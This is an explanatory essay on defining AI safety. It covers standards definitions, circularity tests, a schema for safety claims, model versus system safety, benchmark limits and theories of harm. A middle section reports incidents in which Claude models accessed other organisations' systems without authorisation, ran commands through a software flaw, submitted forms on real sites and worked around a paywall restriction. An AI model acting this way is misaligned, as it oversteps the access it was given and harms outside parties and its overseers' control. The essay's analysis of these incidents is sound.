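# Can AI safety be defined precisely and without circularity?

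## Definitions of AI safety in use, and what makes one precise or circular

AI safety is the property people attribute to an artificial intelligence system when they call it safe, and also the research field that tries to produce systems with that property. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes the "safety case", a structured argument that a system is "acceptably safe" in the setting where it will operate. A company or a regulator can base a decision to deploy on such an argument. Anyone who signs one is claiming that the system is acceptably safe, and it should be possible to say what would make that claim true.

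Under most definitions, a safe AI system is one that avoids harm or keeps the risk of harm acceptable. Taken strictly, "avoids harm" excludes nearly every useful technology, because any car, drug or chatbot with enough users will eventually hurt somebody. So authors write instead that a safe system avoids unacceptable harm, and they must then define "unacceptable". The easiest definition, harm that a safe system would not cause, is circular because it relies on already knowing what "safe" means. A satisfactory definition would be exact enough to settle whether a given system is safe, without using any word that already means "safe".

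### Definitions in use

No single definition has become standard. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, lists proposals that run from "an autonomous car never drives above the speed limit" to "bad things do not happen". Published definitions of safety and of AI safety vary nearly as much:

- ISO/IEC, in *Safety aspects* (2014), define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". ISO and IEC are the international bodies for technical standards, and engineers know this document, which they wrote for people who draft safety standards, as Guide 51.
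- Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, proposes "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI".
- The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has "the property of an AI system being unlikely to cause harm", with deliberate misuse and malfunction both included as routes to harm.
- CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes an area of machine learning research that looks for the causes of unintended behaviour and aims to "develop tools to ensure these systems work safely and reliably".
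- Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define a property of AI systems, that of avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes" to people, environments or institutions even when inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain.
- Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, write that AI safety ensures that systems "function as intended" over their whole lifecycle, while "mitigating risks, preventing harm, and averting undesirable behavior".

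These definitions share three terms. A hazard is a source or condition that could lead to harm, such as a driving system's tendency to misread traffic signs in fog. Harm is a non-trivial setback to someone or something that matters, though authors disagree about which setbacks count. Engineering standards define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

Most of Habli's wording is decades old. The first edition of Guide 51 defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", which ISO/IEC took from a 1986 general vocabulary. Habli adds only that the harm comes from the use of AI. The same formula appears across engineering with varying adjectives. In *Managing Inherent Risk*, Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026) find "unacceptable" risk in the standard IEC 61508 and "unreasonable" risk in the car industry's ISO 26262. They also find military standards that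 define safety absolutely, as freedom from the conditions that can cause death, injury or damage, but whose risk procedures tolerate some risk.

Differences in wording change what counts against a system's safety. Suppose a criminal tricks a language model into writing malicious code. This counts against the model's safety under the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which includes misuse as one of two routes to harm. Lin and colleagues would classify the same event as a matter of security, which they define separately as resilience against intentional attack.

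### The property and the field

The listed definitions cover two kinds of thing. ISO/IEC, Habli, Bengio and colleagues, and Lin and colleagues define a property of a system or of its use. CSET defines a body of research. Ullrich and colleagues begin their definition with the verb "ensures", so grammatically they define an activity, perhaps the work of engineers across a system's life.

Safety as a property of AI systems is distinct from AI safety as a research field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the view that a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. On that view, a project with this aim is still AI safety research even if it makes no system safer. Conversely, a program that sorts a list of surnames may well be safe even though no safety researcher has ever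 looked at it.

The meaning of "safety" does not determine the meaning of the field's name either. According to a note in the *safety* entry of Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, the word's meaning changes slightly in "product safety" and completely in "safety belt". "AI safety" could be either kind of compound. Definitions of the field usually depend on the property, though. CSET's researchers want systems that "work safely", and no one can tell whether the tools succeed without knowing what that means. Harding and Kirk-Giannini avoid this dependence by writing "harms" where CSET writes "safely", although which harms the field should cover is still disputed. The question of precision and circularity is most pressing for the property, and "safety" without qualification means the property from here on.

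### Reporting a meaning, laying one down, replacing one

Some definitions report how speakers use a word, as a dictionary does, and such a report is true or false. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* reports that the term "has come to refer primarily to technical research" on unintended AI behaviour, and in the same passage calls AI safety "a fuzzy catch-all". Braun and colleagues similarly call "safety" in general an "open signifier", a word to which different groups give different meanings.

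Usage is hard to report because people can be wrong about their own. Harding and Kirk-Giannini borrow a distinction between the manifest concept, which speakers believe they apply, and the operative concept, which actually governs their use of the word. They think many AI safety researchers would agree that their field is about reducing harm from AI, but observe that researchers often treat work on bias or privacy as marginal to it. Anyone reporting usage therefore has to choose which of the two concepts to describe.

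In other definitions, the author stipulates what a word will mean for some purpose. Such a definition can be awkward or misleading, but it can't be false. ISO/IEC introduce their terms "for the purposes of this document". Lin and colleagues also stipulate when they distinguish safety from security by whether anyone intended the harm, so that researchers and regulators can match methods to threats.

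The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a third job, explication, which replaces a loose everyday notion with an exact one. His usual example is replacing "warm" with temperature. An explication can be better or worse, but it isn't true or false in the way a dictionary entry is. Carnap asked that the new concept be close enough to the old one to stand in for it, be exact, help in stating general laws, and be as simple as the other requirements allow. A definition that counted a toy with a live mains wire as "safe" would fail the first requirement, however exact it was. Harding and Kirk-Giannini use a similar method, conceptual engineering, which starts from the purposes a concept should serve and asks which concept would serve them best.

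If ordinary usage of "safe" is fuzzy, an accurate report of it will be fuzzy too, so anyone who wants a precise definition has to stipulate or explicate. ISO/IEC do this fairly openly. They call it "a misunderstanding" that the general public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. A lexicographer could not call it that, because the meaning of a common word depends largely on what the public means by it. ISO/IEC also advise drafters to drop the word where they can, and to write "protective helmet" for "safety helmet" and "slip resistant floor-covering" for "safe floor-covering". ISO likewise prefers "fire-resistant" to "fireproof" in *Terminology work* (2009), its standard on how to write definitions.

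### What precision demands

Habli remarks that "it depends" is the common answer to what it means for AI to be safe, and finds that answer somewhat vague. It stops being vague once someone lists what safety depends on. The items on the list are parameters, which must be filled in before a safety claim is true or false. For example, "the driver was speeding" is neither true nor false until the road is specified. Given the road and its speed limit, a speedometer reading settles whether the driver was speeding.

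A definition of safety is precise, then, if it settles cases once its parameters have values, even if no single number holds for every machine. Electropedia's *safety* (2023), an entry written for systems that store electrical energy, is an example. It again defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and a note adds that intolerable risk "should be defined case by case". The limit can therefore vary from case to case, but another note classifies every state of such a system as either safe or unsafe.

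A claim can also be precise even if nobody knows whether it is true. Habli points out that freedom from unacceptable risk is "rarely, if ever, a certainty", and that engineers express it with some degree of confidence. "This beach has more than a billion grains of sand" is precise enough, although nobody will count them. Similarly, "this model's risk is below the limit" may be definitely true or false even if the available tests cannot show which.

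A precise definition can still be wrong. If a safe autonomous car is defined as one that never exceeds the speed limit, it is easy to tell which cars qualify, but a car that ran over pedestrians at a lawful speed would count as safe. ISO calls a definition inaccurate when it is too broad or too narrow.

By this standard, the glossary entry in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is loose. "Unlikely to cause harm" specifies neither a probability nor a unit of exposure, such as a conversation or a day. If a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm in any single conversation and holds a million independent conversations a day, the chance of at least one harm on a given day is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. The chatbot is therefore unlikely to cause harm in a given conversation but likely to cause it on a given day, and the entry doesn't specify which probability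 to use.

Guide 51 does better here because it names several of its parameters. It defines tolerable risk as the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society", so a claim that something is safe needs a context, a society and a date. Guide 51 therefore calls for the tolerable level to be reviewed, particularly when new technology or knowledge makes improvements affordable. This means a toaster could stop being safe without itself changing, which may sound odd but doesn't make the definition imprecise.

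### Circles, regresses and undefined terms

Suppose a reader looks up the words in a definition, then the words in those definitions, and so on. The search can return to the word being defined, which makes the definition circular. It can go on forever through new words, which is a regress. Or it can stop at a word that nobody has defined.

ISO distinguishes two kinds of circular definition. In an inner circle, a single definition repeats the term or part of it, as when someone defines an evergreen tree as a tree with evergreen foliage. In an outer circle, two or more definitions depend on each other. ISO's example is a glossary that defines a virgin forest as a forest that consists of a natural tree stand, and a natural tree stand as a stand of trees grown in a virgin forest. If we substitute the first definition into the second, a natural tree stand becomes a stand of trees grown in a forest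 that consists of a natural tree stand. Defining one of the terms independently removes the circle, here by saying that the trees grew without human interference. The later edition, ISO (2022), still has clauses on substitution and on circular definitions. Philosophers dispute whether every circular definition is faulty, but this kind doesn't help a reader who knows neither term.

A regress is rarer than circularity because it needs a new term at each step, and a glossary has a finite number of words. Looking up each term in a glossary eventually leads back to an earlier term or to one with no entry. Defining "acceptable" can still produce a regress. An acceptable risk might be one that meets an acceptable criterion, an acceptable criterion one that an acceptable procedure produced, and an acceptable procedure one that acceptable people designed. Each "acceptable" applies to something new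 and depends on the next for its meaning.

A definition can acceptably end in an undefined term, since every chain of definitions that is neither circular nor endless must do so. ISO tells writers to work out which concepts are "so basic and familiar that they need not be defined", and lets them rely on general dictionaries for others. A definition of safety should end in a term that people can apply without first deciding what is safe. "Injury" seems to meet this test, but "undesirable" is more doubtful.

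### A substitution test

A reader can test any definition of safety with ISO's substitution principle. The reader replaces each defining word with its own definition, taken from the same document if possible and otherwise from a related document or a dictionary, then repeats this with the result. The process ends when no synonym of "safe" is left, the chain returns to its start, or a word has no definition. Opposites such as "dangerous" count as synonyms here because they help a beginner no more than "safe" does.

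Guide 51's definition passes the test because "safe" does not reappear when "risk", "tolerable" and "harm" are replaced by their definitions. Roughly, a product is then safe when the combined probability and severity of injury, or of damage to health, property or the environment, does not exceed the level that people accept in the context, given society's current values. ISO discourages negative definitions such as "freedom from", but allows them when the opposite is already defined, as "risk" is here.

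ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as risk that is accepted, and the weak point is the word "accepted". Acceptance is a social fact that a survey could in principle establish, but people may accept a risk from a product because they judge the product safe. Explaining why they accept it would then rely on the idea of safety, even though the guide's definitions are not themselves circular. ISO/IEC also write that one can determine tolerable risk by seeking a balance between "the ideal of absolute safety" and what is achievable. "Absolute safety" here can only mean the absence of all risk, and substituting those words removes the apparent circularity.

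The test does not catch a different problem in Guide 51, whose explanation of "safe" seems to conflict with its formal definition. To correct the public's understanding of the word, ISO/IEC explain it as being protected from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm". By that explanation, a building full of asbestos was safe before anyone knew that asbestos damages lungs, but by the formal definition it probably was not, at least if the probability of harm does not depend on what people know.

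Habli's definition relies on the word "unacceptable", which he discusses but does not define. He does say how to decide what is unacceptable, by asking to whom a risk is unacceptable and "given what else", and by involving the people affected or their representatives in the answer. He gives two meanings of "risk". The first, a phrase from an English court case, is the "idea of a possibility of danger", and the second is the technical meaning, the product of likelihood and severity. Only the technical meaning avoids circularity. If risk is the possibility of danger, and danger is what a safe thing is free from, then the definition of safety is circular.

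The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines safety in terms of harm, but its glossary has no entry for harm. The entry for "hazard" helps a little by mentioning loss of life and injury as examples. Several other entries use the word "safe". Robustness, for instance, is defined as "behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances". This is not circular, because the definition of safety does not use robustness.

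CSET's definition contains the word "safely". It would be an inner circle if it were defining safe systems, but it may still be acceptable as a definition of a research field, because ISO permits an adjective from the term to appear in the definition if it is clearly defined elsewhere. CSET's overview of the subject comes close to defining "safe". It divides the problems into robustness, assurance and specification. It explains assurance by whether human operators can easily analyse and understand a system, and specification by whether the system's behaviour matches the designer's intentions. But its explanation of robustness uses "safe" again, since a robust system is one that keeps operating "within safe limits" in unfamiliar settings.

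Lin and colleagues' definition depends on the words "unintended" and "harmful", and they leave "harmful" undefined. They explain the definition as a question of whether a system operates "as it ought to". This explanation is circular if operating as it ought to includes operating safely, and it is hard to see how it could not.

The definition from Ullrich and colleagues uses the term "undesirable behavior", which makes it either too broad or circular. Read broadly, the term covers a translation program that renders idioms clumsily, though nobody would call that program unsafe. Counting only behavior that is undesirable from the standpoint of safety would exclude such cases, but it would define safety in terms of itself.

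### A schema for safety claims

The chains that neither loop nor depend on a vague "ought" stop in two places, at what counts as harm and at how much risk is too much. Together with the parameters, this suggests a common form:

*x is safe in context C if the risk of harms H, measured by R, is at or below level L set by standard J.*

The "if" means "if and only if". None of the definitions above uses this wording, which is a reconstruction of what they would need to settle cases. Filling it in for each definition shows how much that definition leaves open.

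| | x | C | H | R | L | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | product, process, service or system | intended use and foreseeable misuse | injury; damage to health, property or the environment | probability combined with severity | the tolerable level | society's current values |
| Habli | the use of AI | technical, physical and social setting | physical and psychological, but also social and political harms | likelihood times severity | open | open, with a say for those affected |
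| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | AI system | open | open, from misuse or malfunction | probability | "unlikely" | open |
| Lin and colleagues | AI system | uncertain conditions without an attacker | unintended harmful outcomes | open | zero, read strictly | open |

Definitions disagree about what x, the thing said to be safe, can be. Dobbe (2025) argues in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that safety can only be a property of a whole system, including its operators and organisation. On that view, a claim about the safety of a model alone has no suitable x.

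Absolute definitions are the special case of the schema in which L is zero, and they need no J beyond that choice. Any other value of L needs a source. If J is a regulator's published limit, or a record of which risks people do accept, a reader can find L without already having a notion of safety. If J is the rule that the risk be low enough for x to count as safe, the schema is circular. A standard for which risks people ought to accept is harder to classify, because it may already depend on a view about what is safe.

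## What is called safe: a model, a system or a use

In the schema, x is the thing called safe and C is its context. For AI, the three main candidates for x are a model, a system and a use. A model is the trained network, in practice a large file of numbers called weights. A system combines one or more models with other parts, such as an interface and a content filter, and on some accounts includes the people who operate it. A use is what somebody does with a system, such as drafting letters for a housing office. People often say "this model is safe" without specifying C, which leaves the claim incomplete if safety varies with context.

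### The argument from missing context

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a question about AI safety by looking at the model alone. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures the reader to a harmful web page or attachment. The email itself may be an ordinary note about an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which is not in the model's input when it writes the email. To make a model unable to write phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing any emails, including honest marketing. They find the same pattern in biology, where most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about synthetic biology in general, and in disinformation, where someone can add misleading context to an accurate news summary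 after the model has written it.

Whether an output does harm depends on what happens to it, and an adversary can hide that from the model. No rule that the model applies to its input can then separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Hiding the facts is harder when the model is an agent, which acts through software tools. An agent may write the email, build the page and send the message itself, and then it has all the relevant facts. But an adversary can still split the job between several sessions or models, so the argument holds for agents too, although the adversary needs some extra effort.

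Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. An older argument from engineering covers accidents.

### Safety as a property of whole systems

In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020), an engineer at MIT, compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded mall. The gun, its reliability and the pull of the trigger are the same both times, but only the first shot is safe. Leveson also describes a navigation unit that operated safely in the Ariane 4 rocket. Engineers reused the unit in Ariane 5, which flew a different trajectory, and it contributed to that rocket's explosion on its first launch.

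*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mistake with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem's good record in a military tanker was enough evidence that it was safe in the airliner. The airliner's version differed in important ways, pilots did not learn of the differences, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

Engineers in this tradition call safety an emergent property. It arises from how the parts of a system interact with each other and with their surroundings, so engineers cannot establish that a system is safe by inspecting one part. The parts include operators, managers and working procedures as well as machines.

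Dobbe uses this idea to criticise the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, whose glossary defined the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". The technical part of a system produces the outputs, but whether they lead to harm depends on who receives them and what that person does. The glossary also defined a "system" as models plus components such as interfaces and filters, leaving out the users. Dobbe objects that this narrow boundary hides remedies outside the software, such as training operators or banning one kind of use. The 2026 edition's definition, "unlikely to cause harm", meets part of the objection because it no longer mentions outputs, but it still doesn't mention the context of use.

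Kroll and colleagues restated the systems view for AI in 2026. They regard scores on tests of safety, fairness or alignment as properties of a component. In their view, responsible designers need these scores, but the scores do not establish safety. They apply this even to systems in which one large model performs nearly every function, because such a model combines many components and human decisions in a single part.

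What counts as part of a system is partly a matter of choice. Leveson describes a system as an abstraction that a viewer imposes on the world for some purpose. For an airline, an airport consists of check-in counters, ramps and taxiways, while for a retailer it consists of shops and customers. Kroll and colleagues draw the boundary of an AI system widely enough to include cultural beliefs and "political-economic forces". That may suit an inquiry into a disaster, but it is hard to see how anyone could certify a system that broad.

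In a definition, the exact boundary between x, the thing called safe, and C, its context, matters less than it may seem. A doctor who checks every prescription can count as part of either, and the safety claim means the same thing. The claim goes wrong only if it leaves the doctor out of both. The dispute over whether safety belongs to "the model in a context" or to "the system" is therefore partly verbal, and the serious error is to leave out facts that change the risk.

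### One set of weights in three uses

Suppose a language model invents a plausible detail in one of every 200 replies, and that three organisations each put the same weights to work on 10,000 replies a day. Each gets about 50 invented details a day. (A real model's error rate would vary with the task. Holding it fixed isolates the effect of everything else.)

A housing office uses the model to draft letters, and staff read each one before posting it. If they catch nine errors in ten, about five letters a day go out with a mistake, such as the wrong opening hours.

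The second organisation runs a medical advice service with no clinician involved. All 50 inventions, including some about doses, reach patients, who mostly cannot recognise them.

The third lets the model act as an agent with internet access, filling in and submitting forms on real websites without anyone reading them first. Some submissions cannot be withdrawn, and the people they affect may not have chosen to deal with an AI.

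Most people would accept the first use, refuse the second, and want to know much more about the third. Their verdict depends on who reads an output before it takes effect and whether that reader could spot a mistake. It also depends on what the output can do, to whom, and whether anyone can undo it. The model's weights contain none of these facts. People might accept the medical service if a doctor approved each answer, and might refuse the housing office's letters if they were eviction notices that nobody read.

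Utah is making changes of this kind to a real medical system. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes software from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that the software can choose only from a short list of topical treatments and that the pilot lasts one year.

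The software may be identical for patients 100 and 101, but only patient 100's prescription has to get past a doctor first. A claim about the safety of the first stage therefore does not carry over to the second. The case for loosening the review has to rest on evidence gathered along the way. If doctors found no serious error in 500 patients, for instance, they could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below about 0.6 per cent, since 0.994^500 is roughly 0.05. But that figure would hold only for similar patients and the drugs on the list, so it would not show how safely the same software would prescribe antidepressants.

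Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, changed a context in the other direction when it cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes earlier cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the cases involved websites of US government agencies, and Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Cutting web access does not change the model's weights, but a model that submits the same form to a mock website does not affect a government agency.

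Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Without that error, the models' attacks could not have reached anyone outside.

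### What travels with the weights

The same incidents also support the opposite view. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the exercise was not a simulation, its model Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, despite acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. A misconfigured network does not explain that. It looks like a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to conduct a cyberattack, so the disposition may appear only in a narrow set of contexts, but anyone who ran a copy of the same weights would get it too.

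Such dispositions matter more because models are copied. In an institution where several people make a judgement in turn, one may catch another's mistake. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, points out that a model merges much of that judgement into one set of weights, so a systematic flaw reaches every deployment at once unless something downstream catches it. Reliability engineers call this a common-mode failure. Since the flaw comes from the shared weights, it makes more sense to investigate it in the model than separately in each deployment.

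Developers also have to decide whether to release a model before they know how it will be used. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them or control what people connect them to, and knowing that safety depends on context does not help it decide whether to publish. However, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend estimating marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already allow. In work with a larger group, they found that the marginal risk of open models was low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities and substantial for fake intimate images of people who had not consented.

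O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replies to them that to improve safety it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, and sometimes on the system or the deployment. This is surely right, but it is a claim about where to intervene. Leveson could accept it and still hold that safety belongs to the whole system, because a better brake makes a car safer even though no brake is safe or unsafe by itself.

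Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some outputs are a problem however they are used, and give sexual images of children and memorised copyrighted text as examples. They also listed non-consensual intimate images at first, but withdrew that example when a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the person in the image consented. So there are few exceptions, at least for misuse, because an output qualifies only if it is a problem regardless of context.

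Petrol is flammable even in a sealed can. Flammability is a property of the liquid, although we define it by what happens near a flame. Whether a particular garage is a safe place to keep petrol also depends on the garage. Similarly, a model may be able to hack, or tend to work around restrictions, before anyone deploys it. Developers can test for these properties of the model. A claim about safety combines them with facts about the context in which the model is used.

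Tests on a model alone can still settle some questions about safety, but they can more easily show that a model is unsafe than that it is safe. A model that would help any user make a nerve agent is unsafe in nearly every context with unvetted users. However, no list of good dispositions guarantees safety in every context, because someone can always connect a well-behaved model to something that cannot tolerate its mistakes. For a developer who has to decide early, the claim is that releasing the model is safe. Here x is the act of releasing it, and C is the world as it stands, with all the users the developer can foresee. This is a claim about a very broad use, and it is much harder to establish than a claim about acne cream.

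### Safe across a stated range

One compromise is to call a system safe across a stated range of contexts. Engineers already do this for self-driving vehicles by assessing each one within its operational design domain, which specifies such things as road layout, speed limits and weather (McDermid, Jia and Habli, *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, 2025). The paper calls this "downstream" safety. "Upstream" safety, the concern of people who work on the most capable general models, covers factors beyond any one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control or to produce instructions for making bombs.

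The schema can cover a range of contexts if x counts as safe across the range only when it is safe in every context in the range, not just on average. Suppose 99 of every 100 conversations with a chatbot are about drafting and carry no risk of serious harm, while the other is medical and carries a risk of one in 1,000. The average risk per conversation is then one in 100,000, which is below a limit of one in 10,000, even though the risk in the medical conversations is ten times that limit.

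The range also needs to be described without using the idea of safety. "Safe when used responsibly" fails here, because responsible use is hard to explain except as use that keeps the risk down to a safe level. Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, has a better description. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the AI will not issue new prescriptions, handle controlled or addictive substances, or change treatment plans. A pharmacist could check these limits without any opinion about what is safe. The department does call renewals "safe, routine requests" as a reason for choosing the range, but the limits themselves do not use the word "safe".

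Stating a range gives people something to check, but it does not make anything safer. A commenter on the online post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* gives the example of a metal rod in a car, which is equally safe whether or not a safety standard for such rods exists. Stating a range also does not keep a system inside it. The testers in Anthropic's hacking exercises intended a range without internet access, but a configuration error took the models outside it. A claim of safety across a range therefore has to include whatever keeps the use within that range, such as a network setting, a locked drug list or a doctor.

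All of this is harder for general-purpose systems. A car's sensors can measure fog, speed and road type, so the car can at least detect that it is leaving its domain. Conversations offer no comparable measurements. A tenant who asks for help with a letter about damp may then mention that the baby is wheezing, and a drafting tool is now being used for medical advice without anyone having decided that it should be. ISO/IEC's definition also requires the context to include reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the list of foreseeable misuses has no obvious end for a model that can attempt almost any text task.

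Dobbe connects the problem to what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Software designers aren't limited by physical materials, as machine designers are, so they keep adding functions and patches until nobody fully understands what the software should or should not do. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and that a simpler, narrower model may be better in many safety-critical settings.

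The recommendation is sensible, but "oxymoron" is too strong a word, because something with many uses can be safe if it can do little harm in any of them. A pencil, for example, has many uses and is safe in nearly all of them. Capable AI models can do more harm as they become more useful, so the claim that one is safe in every context is unproven, very hard to support and perhaps false, but it is not contradictory.

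The range of approved uses also tends to grow. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello judges most of the 190 drugs in the Doctronic pilot to be low risk, but warns of "scope creep", in which people approve one use of AI and soon find they have allowed many more. Utah had by then allowed another company to renew some psychiatric medications. In October 2026, ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* listed three more pilots, including the one for acne. That pilot permits new prescriptions, which Doctronic's terms rule out. This broke no rules, because each company has its own agreement. But a good record in renewing prescriptions would be poor evidence about writing new ones, much as the tanker's record was poor evidence about the 737 MAX.

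### Reliability and security

Reliability is a different property from safety, but it is the usual substitute because safety depends on context and is harder to define. Leveson calls a system reliable when there are no failures, and defines a failure as the inability of a system or component to perform its specified function, for a specified time, under specified conditions. This definition is not circular, and anyone with the specification can check whether a system meets it.

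High reliability does not guarantee safety. Leveson describes an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Reverse thrust is dangerous in the air, so the software blocked it until it detected a landing, but the conditions it used to detect one were not met that day. The aircraft could not slow down in time and hit a mound at the end of the runway. No component had failed; the error was in the engineers' specification. Kroll and colleagues describe a machine-learning model that American healthcare providers used to select patients for extra care. It used the cost of each patient's care as a proxy for the severity of their illness. Because less money is spent on Black patients with equivalent conditions, the model underestimated how ill they were, and predicting cost more accurately would not have fixed this.

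A system can be safe even if some of its parts are unreliable. Dobbe gives the example of AI weather forecasts in aviation. The forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flights can still be safe because crews get real-time measurements and train for sudden changes in the weather.

Lin and colleagues distinguish security from safety by whether anyone intended the harm. Singhal thinks the standards also differ, with safety judged against the level of risk that a society tolerates across a whole system, and security against a policy that an owner writes, often for a single component. A gun is secure in a cabinet that only its owner can unlock, but that does not make the owner's household safe.

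On this account, some security breaches cause almost no harm. Some of the actions Anthropic reported in October 2026 were of this kind, as when Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that a website charged for. Serious harm can also occur without a breach, as when a medical chatbot that no intruder has accessed recommends a fatal dose.

Singhal also argues that the safety frameworks of the leading AI developers provide security rather than safety, because the developers set the thresholds themselves and mostly check whether the model stays within them. This seems to describe fairly what the frameworks measure, but it is less convincing about their purpose, since many of the thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons, where the developers are plainly worried about harm. Singhal accepts that keeping a model away from dangerous tools can lower real risk, even if it does not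 show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Benchmarks that leave the context out

Much of the public evidence about the safety of AI models comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test prompts with a rule for scoring the replies. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 of them and classifies each by the kinds of risk it tests for, how it turns results into a measure of risk, and how it connects that measure to the world outside the test.

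| What the benchmark does | Number out of 210 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uses fixed, predefined test data | 186 | 89% |
| Tests only for risks already known | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates | 166 | 79% |
| Tests single, isolated exchanges | 143 | 68% |
| States which risks it covers | 72 | 34% |

Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and ask readers to treat the counts as indicative trends, but the pattern is clear enough. A typical benchmark sends a model one message at a time from a fixed list and reports how often the reply was acceptable. This is close to a measure of reliability, with the list as the specified conditions. Hardly any users are ever in those conditions, since people hold long conversations, return the next day and act on what they read.

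The score also measures safety only indirectly. The designers first choose a set of prompts to represent safety, then use a number to represent the model's replies. Each step can lose the connection with harm. For example, Yu and colleagues observe that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm its users experience.

To show what a benchmark for a specific context might look like, Yu and colleagues built one for American teenagers who ask chatbots about their mental health. It includes role-play, indirect disclosures and conversations of several turns. Another language model graded the replies on a scale of therapeutic competence, and it agreed exactly with an expert on 77 per cent of 30 sampled items. The researchers then combined the results with estimates of how many teenagers use each product, how often they raise each problem and how severe it is. The totals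 estimate possible exposure to poor advice, not actual injuries.

In scenarios about teenagers' suicide attempts that led to injury, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each had 12.5 per cent of their replies rated below "good", so they would tie on an ordinary benchmark. Yet the estimated monthly burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model, mainly because Yu and colleagues put its platform's share of these teenagers at 59 per cent, against 3 per cent for Anthropic's. If the two companies exchanged users, the ranking by burden would reverse without any change to either model.

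## Harm: what a safe system is supposed to avoid

The harms H in the schema for safety claims are setbacks, which have to be measured against a baseline. A surgeon who removes an inflamed appendix leaves a wound, but few people would say the surgeon harmed the patient, who would be worse off without the operation.

The most widely discussed definition builds this comparison in. According to the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off, on balance, without it. ("Counterfactual" refers to what would have happened if things had gone differently.)

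ISO/IEC avoid the comparison by listing kinds of injury and damage, and some philosophers similarly list pain, disease, disability and death. A list is simpler, but it counts the surgeon's incision as a harm and can miss harms. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give the example of someone who steals half of a lottery winner's prize. The thief harms the winner, even though having half the prize is not bad in itself.

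### Three kinds of case that trouble the comparative account

In cases of preemption, one cause produces a bad outcome just before another would have. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) takes an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, in which Batman dies of a heart attack and a cannonball hits his body a millisecond later. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack, and the comparative account implies that the heart attack did not harm him. The paper also describes a military drone that mistakenly bombs a refugee camp just before a rebel group would have killed everyone there. A safety record based on the comparative account would omit the bombing.

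The account also makes it hard to distinguish harming people from failing to benefit them. In one example, Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that could have told a user about a cheaper mortgage but didn't has harmed that user.

A further difficulty, which the philosopher Derek Parfit popularized as the non-identity problem, concerns people who would not otherwise have existed. Suppose a fertility clinic uses software to choose which embryo to implant, and a bug makes it choose embryos with a painful hereditary disease. A child is born with the disease but has a life worth living. If the software had worked, the clinic would have implanted another embryo, and this child would never have existed. The bug therefore did not make the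 child worse off, so on this account it did not harm the child, although most people would call the software unsafe.

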